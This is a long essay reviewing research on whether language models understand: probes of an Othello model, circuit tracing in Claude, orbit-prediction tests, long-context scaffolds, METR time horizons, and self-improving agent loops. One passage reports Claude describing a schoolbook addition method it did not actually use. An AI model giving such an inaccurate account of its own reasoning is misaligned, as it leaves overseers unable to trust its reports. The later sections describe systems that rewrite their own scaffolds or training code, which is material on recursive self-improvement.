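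A probe could get many squares right by tracking where players had put discs and ignoring the flips. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) used that strategy as a baseline and found that the linear probe closed 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. The model's activations therefore reflect the flips.

Later papers, such as *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), describe the model as first updating its board and then using it to find legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the model often had the right moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suspect a shortcut, since most empty squares are likely to be legal moves late in the game. Editing the board still changed the late moves as predicted, so the model seems to use both the board and a shortcut.

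### Tracing how Claude gets its answers

A probe finds only what researchers think to look for. With circuit tracing, researchers try to map the steps between a prompt and an answer without deciding in advance what those steps are. Anthropic's researchers applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025, and *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) explains how it works.

Single neurons, the basic units of the network, are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network to reproduce the model's computation with replacement units, only a few of which are active at any time. These units, called features, each tend to stand for one recognisable concept. The researchers then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later ones. This produced a graph with millions of links, which they cut down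 to those that contributed most to the model's output. Because the graph only approximates the model, they tested it by suppressing features in the model itself.

In one case, researchers described a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, pain in the upper right abdomen and slightly raised liver enzymes. When asked which other symptom a doctor should check for, Claude suggested visual disturbances. The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy, but the researchers' graph of Claude's computation linked the patient's symptoms to features for preeclampsia, and those features to its other symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Claude suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a problem with the bile ducts, the other diagnosis in the graph.

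*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025), which reports the same project, shows that Claude can choose a rhyme in advance and fit the rest of the line to it. Given a line that ended in "grab it", Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before it wrote the first word of that second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at that point, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a line leading up to "green". The planning covered only a single line of verse, but it shows that a model trained to predict the next token can plan beyond that token.

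The researchers also asked Claude to add 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum at around 92. Another used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to calculate that the sum ends in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct.

When asked how it had got 95, Claude described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the one and then add the tens. It had actually used a different method. Claude had probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and had learned to do addition separately. So a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong even when its answer is right.

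Models differ in how they add. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, uses the same 28 neurons for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find the month eight months after June, it turns June into 6, adds 8 to get 14, and converts 14 into February in a later layer. The shared neurons are evidence that the model does more than memorise which words go together.

### Good predictions without Newton's law

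A model can also predict almost perfectly without finding the principle behind what it predicts. In the 17th century, the astronomer Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of the planets because he had worked out that their orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that applied to many other problems too:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

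*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model trained to predict orbits, as Kepler did, would also learn Newton's law of gravity, which explains them. The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a model with 109 million weights to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions scored above 0.9999 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to output the force on a planet. If the model had already been using Newton's law, those few examples should have been enough for it to learn to give the correct force.

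The predicted forces were inaccurate. A program that searched for the formula that best described them found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), doesn't include the distance. When the forces came from a simple method that was given the true masses and positions, the program found Newton's law every time.

This test was partly unfair because the force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, which the model couldn't have worked out from the orbit. A planet's mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun. The researchers partly made up for this by giving the model two true forces from each test orbit. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements do reveal their masses, and still got a wrong formula.

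Three commercial LLMs of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took a smaller version of the test. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and ten of the forces, but was not told that those ten numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although any of the three models could have stated Newton's law. The test covered only five solar systems, and much better models have come out since.

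This method examines how a model learns a new task, not what its activations contain. Vafa and colleagues prefer it because several different facts may be readable from the same activations, and a probe doesn't show which of them the model relies on. Their results for Othello were less favourable than those of the earlier studies, since what a model had learned about the board helped with some new tasks but not others. They trained models to attach arbitrary labels to boards, and checked whether different orders of moves that led to the same board got the same label. A model that had learned Othello was no more consistent than one that hadn't. But when the new task was to say which colour had more discs, the model that had learned Othello was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the other model.

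*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found a likely reason for the failure with orbits. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, with no indication that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. It had learned only an imprecise map of space, which is a poor basis for calculating distances. The new study used simpler orbits and gave the model positions as ordinary numbers.

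The result then depended on how many past positions the model could use. With 100 positions, a linear probe could read the dimensions of the ellipse from the model's activations almost perfectly, and the forces less well. With only the last two, it could read the forces almost perfectly and the ellipse less well. Two recent positions are enough to calculate the next one using Newton's physics, but they give little information for fitting an ellipse.

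Probing suggests that a model of this general type can learn something like Newton's forces, but Liu and colleagues did not test by intervention whether the model used them. Training favors whatever predicts best, which need not be the underlying law. The model with the longer context made better predictions, so training did not push it toward learning forces.

### Grades of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz, whose paper appeared in the journal *Philosophical Studies* in 2026, use findings like these to replace the question of whether LLMs understand with a scale. They start from the idea, common among philosophers, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected. They distinguish three grades:

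- **Conceptual understanding** means that the model has one internal representation for the many ways in which a thing can appear, as Claude has for the Golden Gate Bridge.
- **State-of-the-world understanding** means that it connects such representations into facts, such as that Michael Jordan played basketball, and keeps track of changes. The Othello board fits here.
- **Principled understanding** means that it has found a compact procedure that covers many cases, so that it no longer needs to memorise them.

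Their main example of the third grade is a small network that learned to add numbers as if on a clock, where the count returns to zero after a fixed number. For a long time it gave correct answers only for sums in its training data, then quite suddenly it got the others right too. Researchers who examined its internal workings found that it represented numbers as angles on circles and added the angles.

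On this scale, the original orbit model fell short of principled understanding despite its good predictions. A model can also reach different grades in different subjects, which fits the evidence better than a single yes or no. But the scale measures internal organisation, so someone who thinks, like Searle, that understanding requires consciousness will say that it measures the wrong thing.

### Many mechanisms at once

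Claude's addition doesn't fit neatly into any grade, because it combines a rough estimate with a rule about last digits. In their September 2026 paper, Queloz and Beckmann argue that such mixtures are typical of LLMs, and call this polyphony. They compare a model to a jury whose members are replaced every day and leave notes for their successors. Some jurors are experts and others judge witnesses by their manner, but the jury has to reach one verdict from all the notes.

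Shallow mechanisms in a language model sometimes outweigh those that track logic. Researchers found a mechanism in language models that correctly distinguishes valid arguments from invalid ones. But the models were less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being "institutions" than one about apples being fruit, because other mechanisms responded to how plausible the statements were.

Queloz and Beckmann therefore propose that a model understands what it is doing in a particular case if it contains mechanisms that reflect how the subject really works, the case activates them correctly, and they control the answer. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) calls the understanding of such networks fractured. Queloz and Beckmann dislike the word because it suggests a defect, even though the parts can be more accurate together than separately, as they are in Claude's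 addition.

If they are right, a mistake doesn't prove that a model lacks understanding. When GPT-4o explained a rhyme scheme, broke it and then recognised the error, it may have had the relevant knowledge but failed to use it while writing. Correct answers don't prove understanding either. GPT-2, an early LLM, learned to judge whether film reviews were positive, but it relied partly on which actors they named. Replacing a name often reversed its judgment.

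This account could excuse any failure, since a defender can always say that the model had the right mechanism but other mechanisms overrode it. The claim is only useful if researchers can find the mechanism. They did so in some models that made mistakes in balancing brackets, and amplifying the models' more reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. Nobody has done this for GPT-4o's rhymes. Most of the evidence also comes from models much smaller than today's best.

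### Having a map, using it and making one

A critic can accept that a model contains a map of its subject but deny that the model uses it as one. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained a model on taxi journeys through Manhattan. It nearly always predicted legal turns, but some of its routes implied streets that can't exist, and it did much worse when they forced it to take detours. They concluded that the model was far from having learned the real street map.

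Queloz and Beckmann report a different explanation, based on later work with another colleague that they have not yet published. They recovered an accurate map from the model's activations, but on detours the model represented its own position on the map too weakly, so it could act as if it were at the wrong junction. If this holds up, the model's errors came from losing track of its position rather than from a bad map, and they would need a different remedy.

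For Othello, the interventions answer this objection, because changing the internal board changed the moves. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, accepts this but raises another objection. In Wu's example, two systems have the same accurate map of six places and the same method for finding routes. Both can answer every question about the map, including questions nobody has asked before. Both then receive complete reports about six new places, but only one draws a new map, while the other keeps using the old one. No test on the old map could have revealed this difference.

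Training produced the Othello model's internal representation of the board, and the finished model uses it. This doesn't show that the finished model could work out the rules of another game from examples. Wu argues that this ability needs separate evidence, such as puzzles in which a system has to find a new rule, but doesn't claim that LLMs lack it. A system that is supposed to make discoveries or improve itself would need this ability, because it would have to build new representations as well as use existing ones.

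### What is left of "only surface statistics"?

LLMs contain more than statistics about which words follow which. The Othello model gave the right moves for impossible boards, and Claude reached a diagnosis that was not in its prompt. Keller and Eisenmann think critics are wrong to infer that a model is simple because its training objective is, since a model may need elaborate mechanisms to meet a simple objective well.

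The weaker claim that LLMs often rely on surface patterns is true. Nobody knows how often the best current models do so, because researchers have explained only a small part of what happens inside any large model. As the orbit example shows, a model can also predict something accurately without having learned what causes it.

The Othello result only partly resolves LeCun's doubts. The model tracks the state of its world, but that world has 64 squares and a few fixed rules, so the result provides little evidence about whether an LLM can learn how objects behave in a kitchen.

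These findings hardly affect the argument about meaning. Like Bender and Koller's octopus, the Othello model learned only from a stream of symbols, yet it formed an internal representation of how the board was arranged. Bender and Koller could reply that the model doesn't know a disc is something a person can pick up, and Searle could reply that its internal board is only more symbols. They could accept every measurement and still hold these views, so no probe or intervention could prove them wrong.

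## Do longer context and better engineering close the gap?

Eric Schmidt's list of coming advances began with an "infinite context window" and agents that reason in steps. The first changes how much text a model receives, and the second changes what happens to its output. If these were enough to make an LLM behave like an intelligent person, the engineering around a model would matter more than what the model has learned.

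### More text at once

*Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) gives the example of a model that can take in 4,096 tokens at a time, or about 3,000 English words. GPT-5, from August 2025, accepts 272,000 tokens, about 200,000 words. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, accepts a million.

A longer window lets a model connect a clause on page 3 of a contract with an exception on page 400. It also leaves more room for in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt. Suppose a company sorts customer complaints with private codes. If someone pastes in 50 sorted complaints and then a new one, the model can often work out the right code, although it never saw the codes in training and its weights stay the same. But it loses this ability once the examples are no longer in the window.

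A text can also fit in the window and still be too long for the model to use well. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) compares three kinds of task. In the easiest, the model has to find one phrase or number in a mass of unrelated text. Leading models do this reliably even with more than a million tokens, because there is only one thing to find however long the text gets. In the second, the model sorts every item in a long list into categories and answers a question about the totals, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the text. The third is about pairs of items. A list of 1,000 items contains 499,500 pairs, and doubling the list roughly quadruples that number.

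GPT-5 scored 44 out of 100 on the totals task with 131,000 tokens, less than half of its context window. It scored 0.1 on the pairs task with only 32,000 tokens. The pairs task requires a very long answer, so part of the failure may come from writing the answer rather than reading the text. Newer models can probably handle longer texts, but the number of pairs grows so fast that a bigger window alone wouldn't help for long.

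### Keeping the text out of the window

Engineers have several ways to give a model access to a long text without having it read everything at once. With retrieval, software searches documents for passages related to the question and adds only those to the prompt. With compaction, the scaffold replaces older text with a summary when the context window fills up, so any details the summary omits are lost. With written memory, the agent keeps documents or its own notes in files and opens them as needed.

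Zhang and colleagues' recursive language model takes the idea of a file further:

1. The scaffold stores the whole text in a programming environment. The model receives only the text's length, its first few words and instructions for getting at the rest.
2. The model writes a short program that inspects the text or cuts it into pieces.
3. The program can call a language model on every piece, thousands of times if necessary, and save the answers.
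4. The scaffold returns only a short extract of what the program printed, so the window stays almost empty, and the model writes its next program.
5. When the model marks a result as final, the scaffold hands it to the user.

For the totals task, the program can ask a smaller model to categorize each item in turn, then add up the answers with ordinary arithmetic. The table shows scores out of 100, with GPT-5 as the main model.

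| Method | Questions about 1,000 documents (6–11 million tokens) | Totals (131,000 tokens) | Pairs (32,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0 (text does not fit) | 44 | 0.1 |
| Retrieval | 51 | 38 | 25 |
| Compaction | 71 | 46 | 0.1 |
| Coding agent with the text in a file | 94 | 52 | 5 |
| Recursive, one level of calls | 91 | 56 | 58 |
| Recursive, three levels | 92 | 58 | 76 |

Retrieval helped when the answer depended on a few passages, but not when it depended on every line. On the document questions, an ordinary coding agent did as well as the recursive design once the text was in a file. Recursion helped most on the questions about pairs, where every existing method the researchers tried scored below 30. That test had only 20 questions, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

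The same scaffold helped Qwen3-Coder, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, much less. It scored 23 on the pairs with one level of calls and slightly lower with more, because its programs often contained errors and the further calls repeated them. When the researchers trained a much smaller Qwen model on 1,000 examples of the method, its scores rose by a median of 28%. So how much a scaffold helps depends on what the model has already learned in training.

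### Any computation, in principle

An LLM with an external memory can carry out any computation that a computer can. On its own, a model with a fixed context window can receive only a finite number of different prompts. If it always gives the same answer to the same prompt, it is equivalent to a machine with a fixed number of states, which can't check whether brackets match in arbitrarily long texts.

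Schuurmans removed this limit by connecting Google's Flan-U-PaLM to a memory that simple software reads and writes. He then had the model imitate a universal Turing machine, a simple device that moves along an endless tape and can run any program written on it. The machine has 15 states and two symbols, 0 and 1. For each combination of state and symbol, a fixed table lists what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. If the machine reads a 0 in state A, for example, it writes 0, moves right and goes to state B.

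The 30 combinations of state and symbol need only 29 different prompts, because one state ignores the symbol. Schuurmans tried all 29, and the model answered each correctly. Because he had set it to always give the same answer to the same prompt, it would also get every later step right, however long the computation. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) reached the same conclusion for a model without the external memory.

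This doesn't make LLMs reliable at ordinary work. The proof succeeds because Schuurmans reduced the model's job to 29 prompts and could test them all, but nobody can list every prompt that a year of bookkeeping will produce. Even with only 29 prompts, some other models failed, and Schuurmans used only "if, then" instructions because he couldn't get reliable answers to "if, then, else" ones.

A universal machine also needs a program. If some program behaves like an intelligent person, an LLM with enough memory could run it, but so could the man in Searle's Chinese room, given enough paper, and somebody would still have to find the program.

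### One error in a hundred

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the result. Its chance of completing 100 steps is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Now let the scaffold run every step three times and take the majority answer. A step fails only if at least two of the three attempts are wrong, which has a probability of

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

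The chance of completing 100 steps rises to 0.9997¹⁰⁰, or about 97%. For 1,000 steps it is about 74%, compared with 0.004% without voting.

Voting only works if the attempts fail independently. If the model misreads an instruction the same way every time, the majority will be wrong too. Suppose the error rate is still 1%, but the model gets one step in a thousand wrong the same way every time. Then the chance of completing 100 steps with three votes falls from 97% to about 88%. More votes can't raise it above about 90%, and for 1,000 steps the limit is about 37%.

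Agents do repeat their errors. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran GPT-5 several times on each of a set of software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Voting across runs could help only on the tasks with mixed results.

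An external check is more powerful than a vote because it can identify a correct answer even if only one attempt produces it. An agent that succeeds in 30% of independent attempts has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Lean provided this check for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and tests can provide it for a computer program. Another LLM is a weaker checker. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), a mathematical study, leaves debates between agents out of its main theory because the agents' messages can be "soft, persuasive, and sometimes confidently wrong".

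### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) describes MAKER, a system that used voting to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. That year's reasoning models had trouble with the puzzle at around eight disks. The 20-disk version takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER got every one right.

MAKER makes new calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model, for every move. Each prompt contains the strategy, the disk positions and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the new positions, which the scaffold puts into the next prompt. No call includes the full history, so the context never grows.

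For each move, the scaffold collects answers until one is ahead of every other by k votes. If the model gives the right answer with probability p, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If p is 99%, the system would complete all the moves about a third of the time with a lead of three votes, and about 99% of the time with a lead of four. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs few extra votes per step. GPT-4.1 mini was wrong roughly once in a thousand answers, and a lead of three was enough.

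The formula assumes independent errors, so the researchers also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. The reasoning behind such answers had often gone wrong, and discarding them reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Even so, move 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and the model repeatedly read one list from the wrong end. It took disk 14 to be on top instead of disk 2, and so proposed an illegal move. The right answer eventually won, but if the misreading had been more common than the correct reading, extra votes would have made the wrong move more likely to win.

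MAKER shows that an unreliable model can follow instructions very reliably inside a good scaffold. It is much weaker evidence that the model can solve problems, because the researchers supplied the strategy. The model had to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move hadn't involved it, and otherwise make the only legal move with another disk. A few lines of ordinary code could do the same. Meyerson and colleagues accept this and say they wanted to test execution separately from insight. They also report that LLMs most often suggest this same strategy when nobody gives them one.

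In a smaller experiment, agents voted on how to split up a problem as well as on the answers. The system multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers without error and got 95% of six-digit pairs right. But there is an obvious way to split up multiplication. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can break into such small steps.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

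METR measures how agents do on longer tasks that nobody has cut up for them. It introduced its measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR first times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then runs AI agents on the same tasks. For each agent it fits a curve of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

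where t is the time a person needs, b sets how steeply success falls off, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. An agent with a two-hour horizon is therefore expected to succeed half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The agent itself usually works several times faster.

The first four estimates below come from METR (2026), which revised the set of tasks in January. The last comes from Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

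| Model | Time horizon at 50% success | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon estimates and warned that its tasks could not give reliable estimates above 16 hours. The horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months for models released since 2023.

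METR responded on November 20, 2026 with longer, more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were worse at tasks that require judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

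The growth in the horizon is better established than any single value. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. In the January set, METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

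In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

Gary Marcus objects to the 50% standard in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, pointing out that reliability has been the main problem with generative AI and that a graph of 50% success doesn't address it. METR also publishes horizons for 80% success, which are much shorter but have grown at a similar rate.

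The tasks are also tidier than real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR had acknowledged: a program scores every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, and few penalize mistakes. METR adds that its human completion times are closer to those of a new hire or freelancer than to those of someone who knows the project. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that agents handle much shorter tasks in real research than the graph suggests.

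These objections limit what a 12-hour horizon means, but they don't account for the growth from a few minutes in 2023 to many hours in 2026.

### How much of this is engineering?

Marcus thinks much of the recent progress came from tools, checks and harnesses rather than from larger models. METR has some evidence on this from January, when it moved its tests to different software with a different scaffold. On the same tasks, o3's horizon rose from 116 to 119 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 56 to 57. Over a longer period, new models raised the horizon from 3.5 minutes to more than five hours.

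Both scaffolds gave the models tools and let them work in many steps, so the comparison doesn't show how the models would have done without tools or repeated steps. They would have done far worse, because they couldn't have run their code and corrected it. But once an agent has a decent scaffold, changing the scaffold seems to matter much less than switching to a better model. The recursive design is an exception on texts too long for a model to process at once, though even there GPT-5 gained far more from it than Qwen3-Coder did.

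More context and better engineering have therefore not been enough to close the gap for the models tested so far. Engineering can help a model use its abilities reliably, much as a persona prompt helped GPT-4.5 use its knowledge of people to imitate one convincingly, but most of the ability came from training. Good evidence does support the weaker claim that today's models can do much more than they show in a plain chat window.

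### Whose understanding is it?

If a scaffold makes a system capable, a sceptic can credit the scaffold's designers. This is mostly fair for MAKER, whose designers supplied the strategy and split up the task. The model applied a rule, and the voting software only compared answers.

In other cases it is harder to tell what produced a gain, but researchers can remove one contribution and measure how the score changes. Zhang and colleagues did something like this with GPT-5.2 on problems made of many interdependent parts. The model scored 39% on its own, 51% as a recursive language model, and 66% when the researchers also gave it hints about how to break the problems down. In chess, the recursive scaffold raised the score from 37% to 93% without hints, so the model found a good way to divide the work by itself. In mathematics, the scaffold lowered the score from 26% to 6%, and it rose to 32%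 only with hints, so people supplied the part of the understanding that the model lacked.

The whole system can also have knowledge that neither the model nor its designers have. If the agent from the earlier invoice example saves a note that some suppliers send scans, it will handle next month's invoices correctly, even though the designers never heard of these suppliers and the model's weights contain nothing about them. This resembles the systems reply to Searle. On ability-based accounts of understanding, the agent understands the invoices better with the note than without it.

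The division of credit matters when something happens that the designers didn't foresee. A nurse who knows why a checklist exists and a temporary worker who only follows it may do equally well until a patient reacts in a way the list doesn't cover. MAKER would be in the temporary worker's position if someone changed the puzzle's rules, because its prompts would still contain the old strategy. An agent that can notice the change and write a new strategy depends less on its designers, and some agents now rewrite parts of their own scaffold.

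## How can a language-model system improve itself?

Some self-improving systems rewrite their own scaffold. Others change the model's weights, the code that trains models, or the whole training recipe. In each case, software proposes a change, tests it and keeps it if the result is better. A test may take five minutes or several weeks, and its length largely determines how many changes a system can try.

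### Rewriting the scaffold

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite was an improvement. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls this a beautiful idea that nobody can build. For example, whether a new search tool helps an agent depends on how the model uses it, and no one can prove that in advance.

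Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one simple coding agent, which consists of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two tools, and repeats these steps:

1. Software picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at coding problems and proposes one new feature.
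3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts a set of coding problems, and automatic tests determine its score.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive. If not, the software discards it.

After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues, up from 20% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of problems in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The first agent could only overwrite whole files, but its descendants could replace a single passage. They also made several attempts at a problem and chose the best.

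The starting agent was deliberately basic, so part of this gain came from rediscovering what human engineers already build into agents. The best agent was about as good as a leading open-source one and worse than the best commercial ones. Its new features also helped a newer model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold scored 19% and the evolved one 59.5%. The improvements transferred unevenly between the two sets of problems. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench doubled the original score on Polyglot, while the one that evolved on Polyglot only raised the SWE-bench score from 20% to 24.5%.

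The design assumes that an agent better at coding problems is also better at improving itself. A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, relies less on this assumption. It guides the search by a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

The company Weco AI applied a similar loop to an agent that does AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an inner agent that works on tasks such as training a model to reach a target, and an outer agent that rewrites the inner agent's code. The outer loop keeps a rewrite only if the inner agent's solutions do better on data that the inner agent never sees. Every version gets the same dollar budget, so none can score higher by spending more.

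In eight days the system, AIDE², tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, and the inner agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own product, which its engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749. The final agent also matched or beat that product on four outside benchmarks, including one in weather forecasting, which none of the selection tasks had covered. Two more runs kept only two and four rewrites, so the first run may have been lucky.

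The fixed budget excludes the search itself, including its 99 rewrites and all their test runs. *Dalek* (2026) cites a study that found automatic scaffold rewriting was not consistently better than plain repeated attempts given the same feedback and computation. It also describes STOP, an early self-improving program whose results improved from round to round with GPT-4 but worsened with weaker models.

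*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports 13 rounds of changes to the scaffold around Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. The first change fixed the format in which the model submitted its plans and raised the score from 0.156 to 0.204. The next two changes together added 0.021, and a judge then rejected every proposal for two rounds. Later changes to the tools helped again, but the paper's full title raises the question of when training the weights should take over.

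### Training on checked answers

A model can also learn from its own output. In 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues at Stanford and Google showed how with a method called STaR:

1. The model works through a question in writing and gives an answer.
2. A program compares the answer with the known correct one and keeps the reasoning only if they match.
3. Where the model was wrong, it sees the correct answer and writes reasoning that leads to it.
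4. Software trains the original model on all the reasoning it has kept, and the new model starts again at step 1.

A model with 6 billion weights correctly answered 72.5% of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, compared with 60% when the researchers trained it to answer without reasoning. The check was imperfect because each question had five options, so a guess would be right one time in five regardless of the reasoning. Salvaggio attributes much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics to a training method that follows the same principle on a far larger scale.

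STaR needs a supply of questions with known answers. Self-play removes that need, as it did for AlphaGo Zero, because the rules of Go determine who has won. In 2025 a group led from Tsinghua University built a version for language models called Absolute Zero, in which one model both sets and solves small programming puzzles. The model writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. The model then has to predict that output without running anything. If it solves a puzzle in a share s of its attempts, it earns a reward for having set the puzzle of

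1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1.

A puzzle that the model solves one time in four earns 0.75, while one that it always or never solves earns nothing. This keeps the puzzles close to the limit of the model's ability. The trained model outperformed similar models that had learned from tens of thousands of human-made problems, although it too had started from a model trained on human text.

In SEAL, a method researchers at MIT published in 2025, a model reads a passage and writes study notes on what follows from it. Software trains a copy of the model on these notes, then tests the copy on questions about the passage without showing it the text. The model learns to write better notes by training on those that led to better answers. A model with 7 billion weights answered 33% of the questions correctly before any training on the passage or notes, 33.5% after training on the passage itself, and 47%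 after training on its own improved notes. Training on notes from the much larger GPT-4.1 gave 46.3%. But when the model learned one passage after another, it got worse at questions about the earlier ones.

### Improving the algorithms that train models

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve designs new algorithms, which had seemed one of the safer jobs in AI research, according to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* (2026). People give AlphaEvolve a working program, mark the parts it may change, and supply code that scores any version. AlphaEvolve then puts some of the best versions so far into a prompt, and Gemini models suggest edits. The scoring code runs each edited program, and AlphaEvolve saves the good ones in a database that it uses to build the next prompts.

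AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969. It also achieved a 23% speedup in a piece of code that Google uses to train Gemini, which shortened the whole training run by 1%. Because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, it had slightly sped up the development of its own successors. When Google's researchers presented the system in May 2025, they called such gains moderate and said that the gains took months to feed into the next version.

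Bentley, who thinks talk of AIs building better AIs is nonsense, points out in Live Science that programs have improved by trial and selection for decades. AlphaEvolve uses the same method, but the older programs mostly relied on random changes, and a random change to a long piece of code usually breaks it. An LLM can suggest changes that a programmer might make, which wastes far fewer tests.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy applied the idea to training code in 2026. His *autoresearch* project has an agent edit the script that trains a small language model, run it for five minutes and keep the edit if the model predicts text better. About 700 attempts produced 20 useful changes, which together cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%.

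### Running the whole training process

With a large model, a single experiment can take weeks, so an agent can't try 700 things. Shi, He and colleagues (2026), in *A-Evolve-Training*, describe how a group at Amazon handled this with a model of 30 billion weights, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano. The model had already learned to predict text, and agents took over the later training that makes a model good at particular tasks. Each of the four rounds went as follows:

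1. Software makes eight copies of a training setup that people have tested. One is left for a plain run, to show how much scores vary by chance.
2. On the other seven, coding agents each explore a different kind of change, such as the mix of training data. They edit the code, launch the training, repair crashes and measure the result.
3. Another agent summarises the results and looks up the scores on a public leaderboard.
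4. A further agent rewrites the search plan for the next round, under rules that it can't change.

The leaderboard was for a competition in logic puzzles, where a model has to find a hidden rule and apply it. The agents also had an internal test they could run as often as they liked.

| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
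| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The final model ranked eighth among about 4,000 entries, and the best human entry scored 0.87. In round 3 the agents greatly improved their score on the internal test, mainly by training for one kind of puzzle the model was weak at, but the leaderboard score hardly moved. The plan for round 4 was therefore to try changes that might lower the internal score and raise the leaderboard score.

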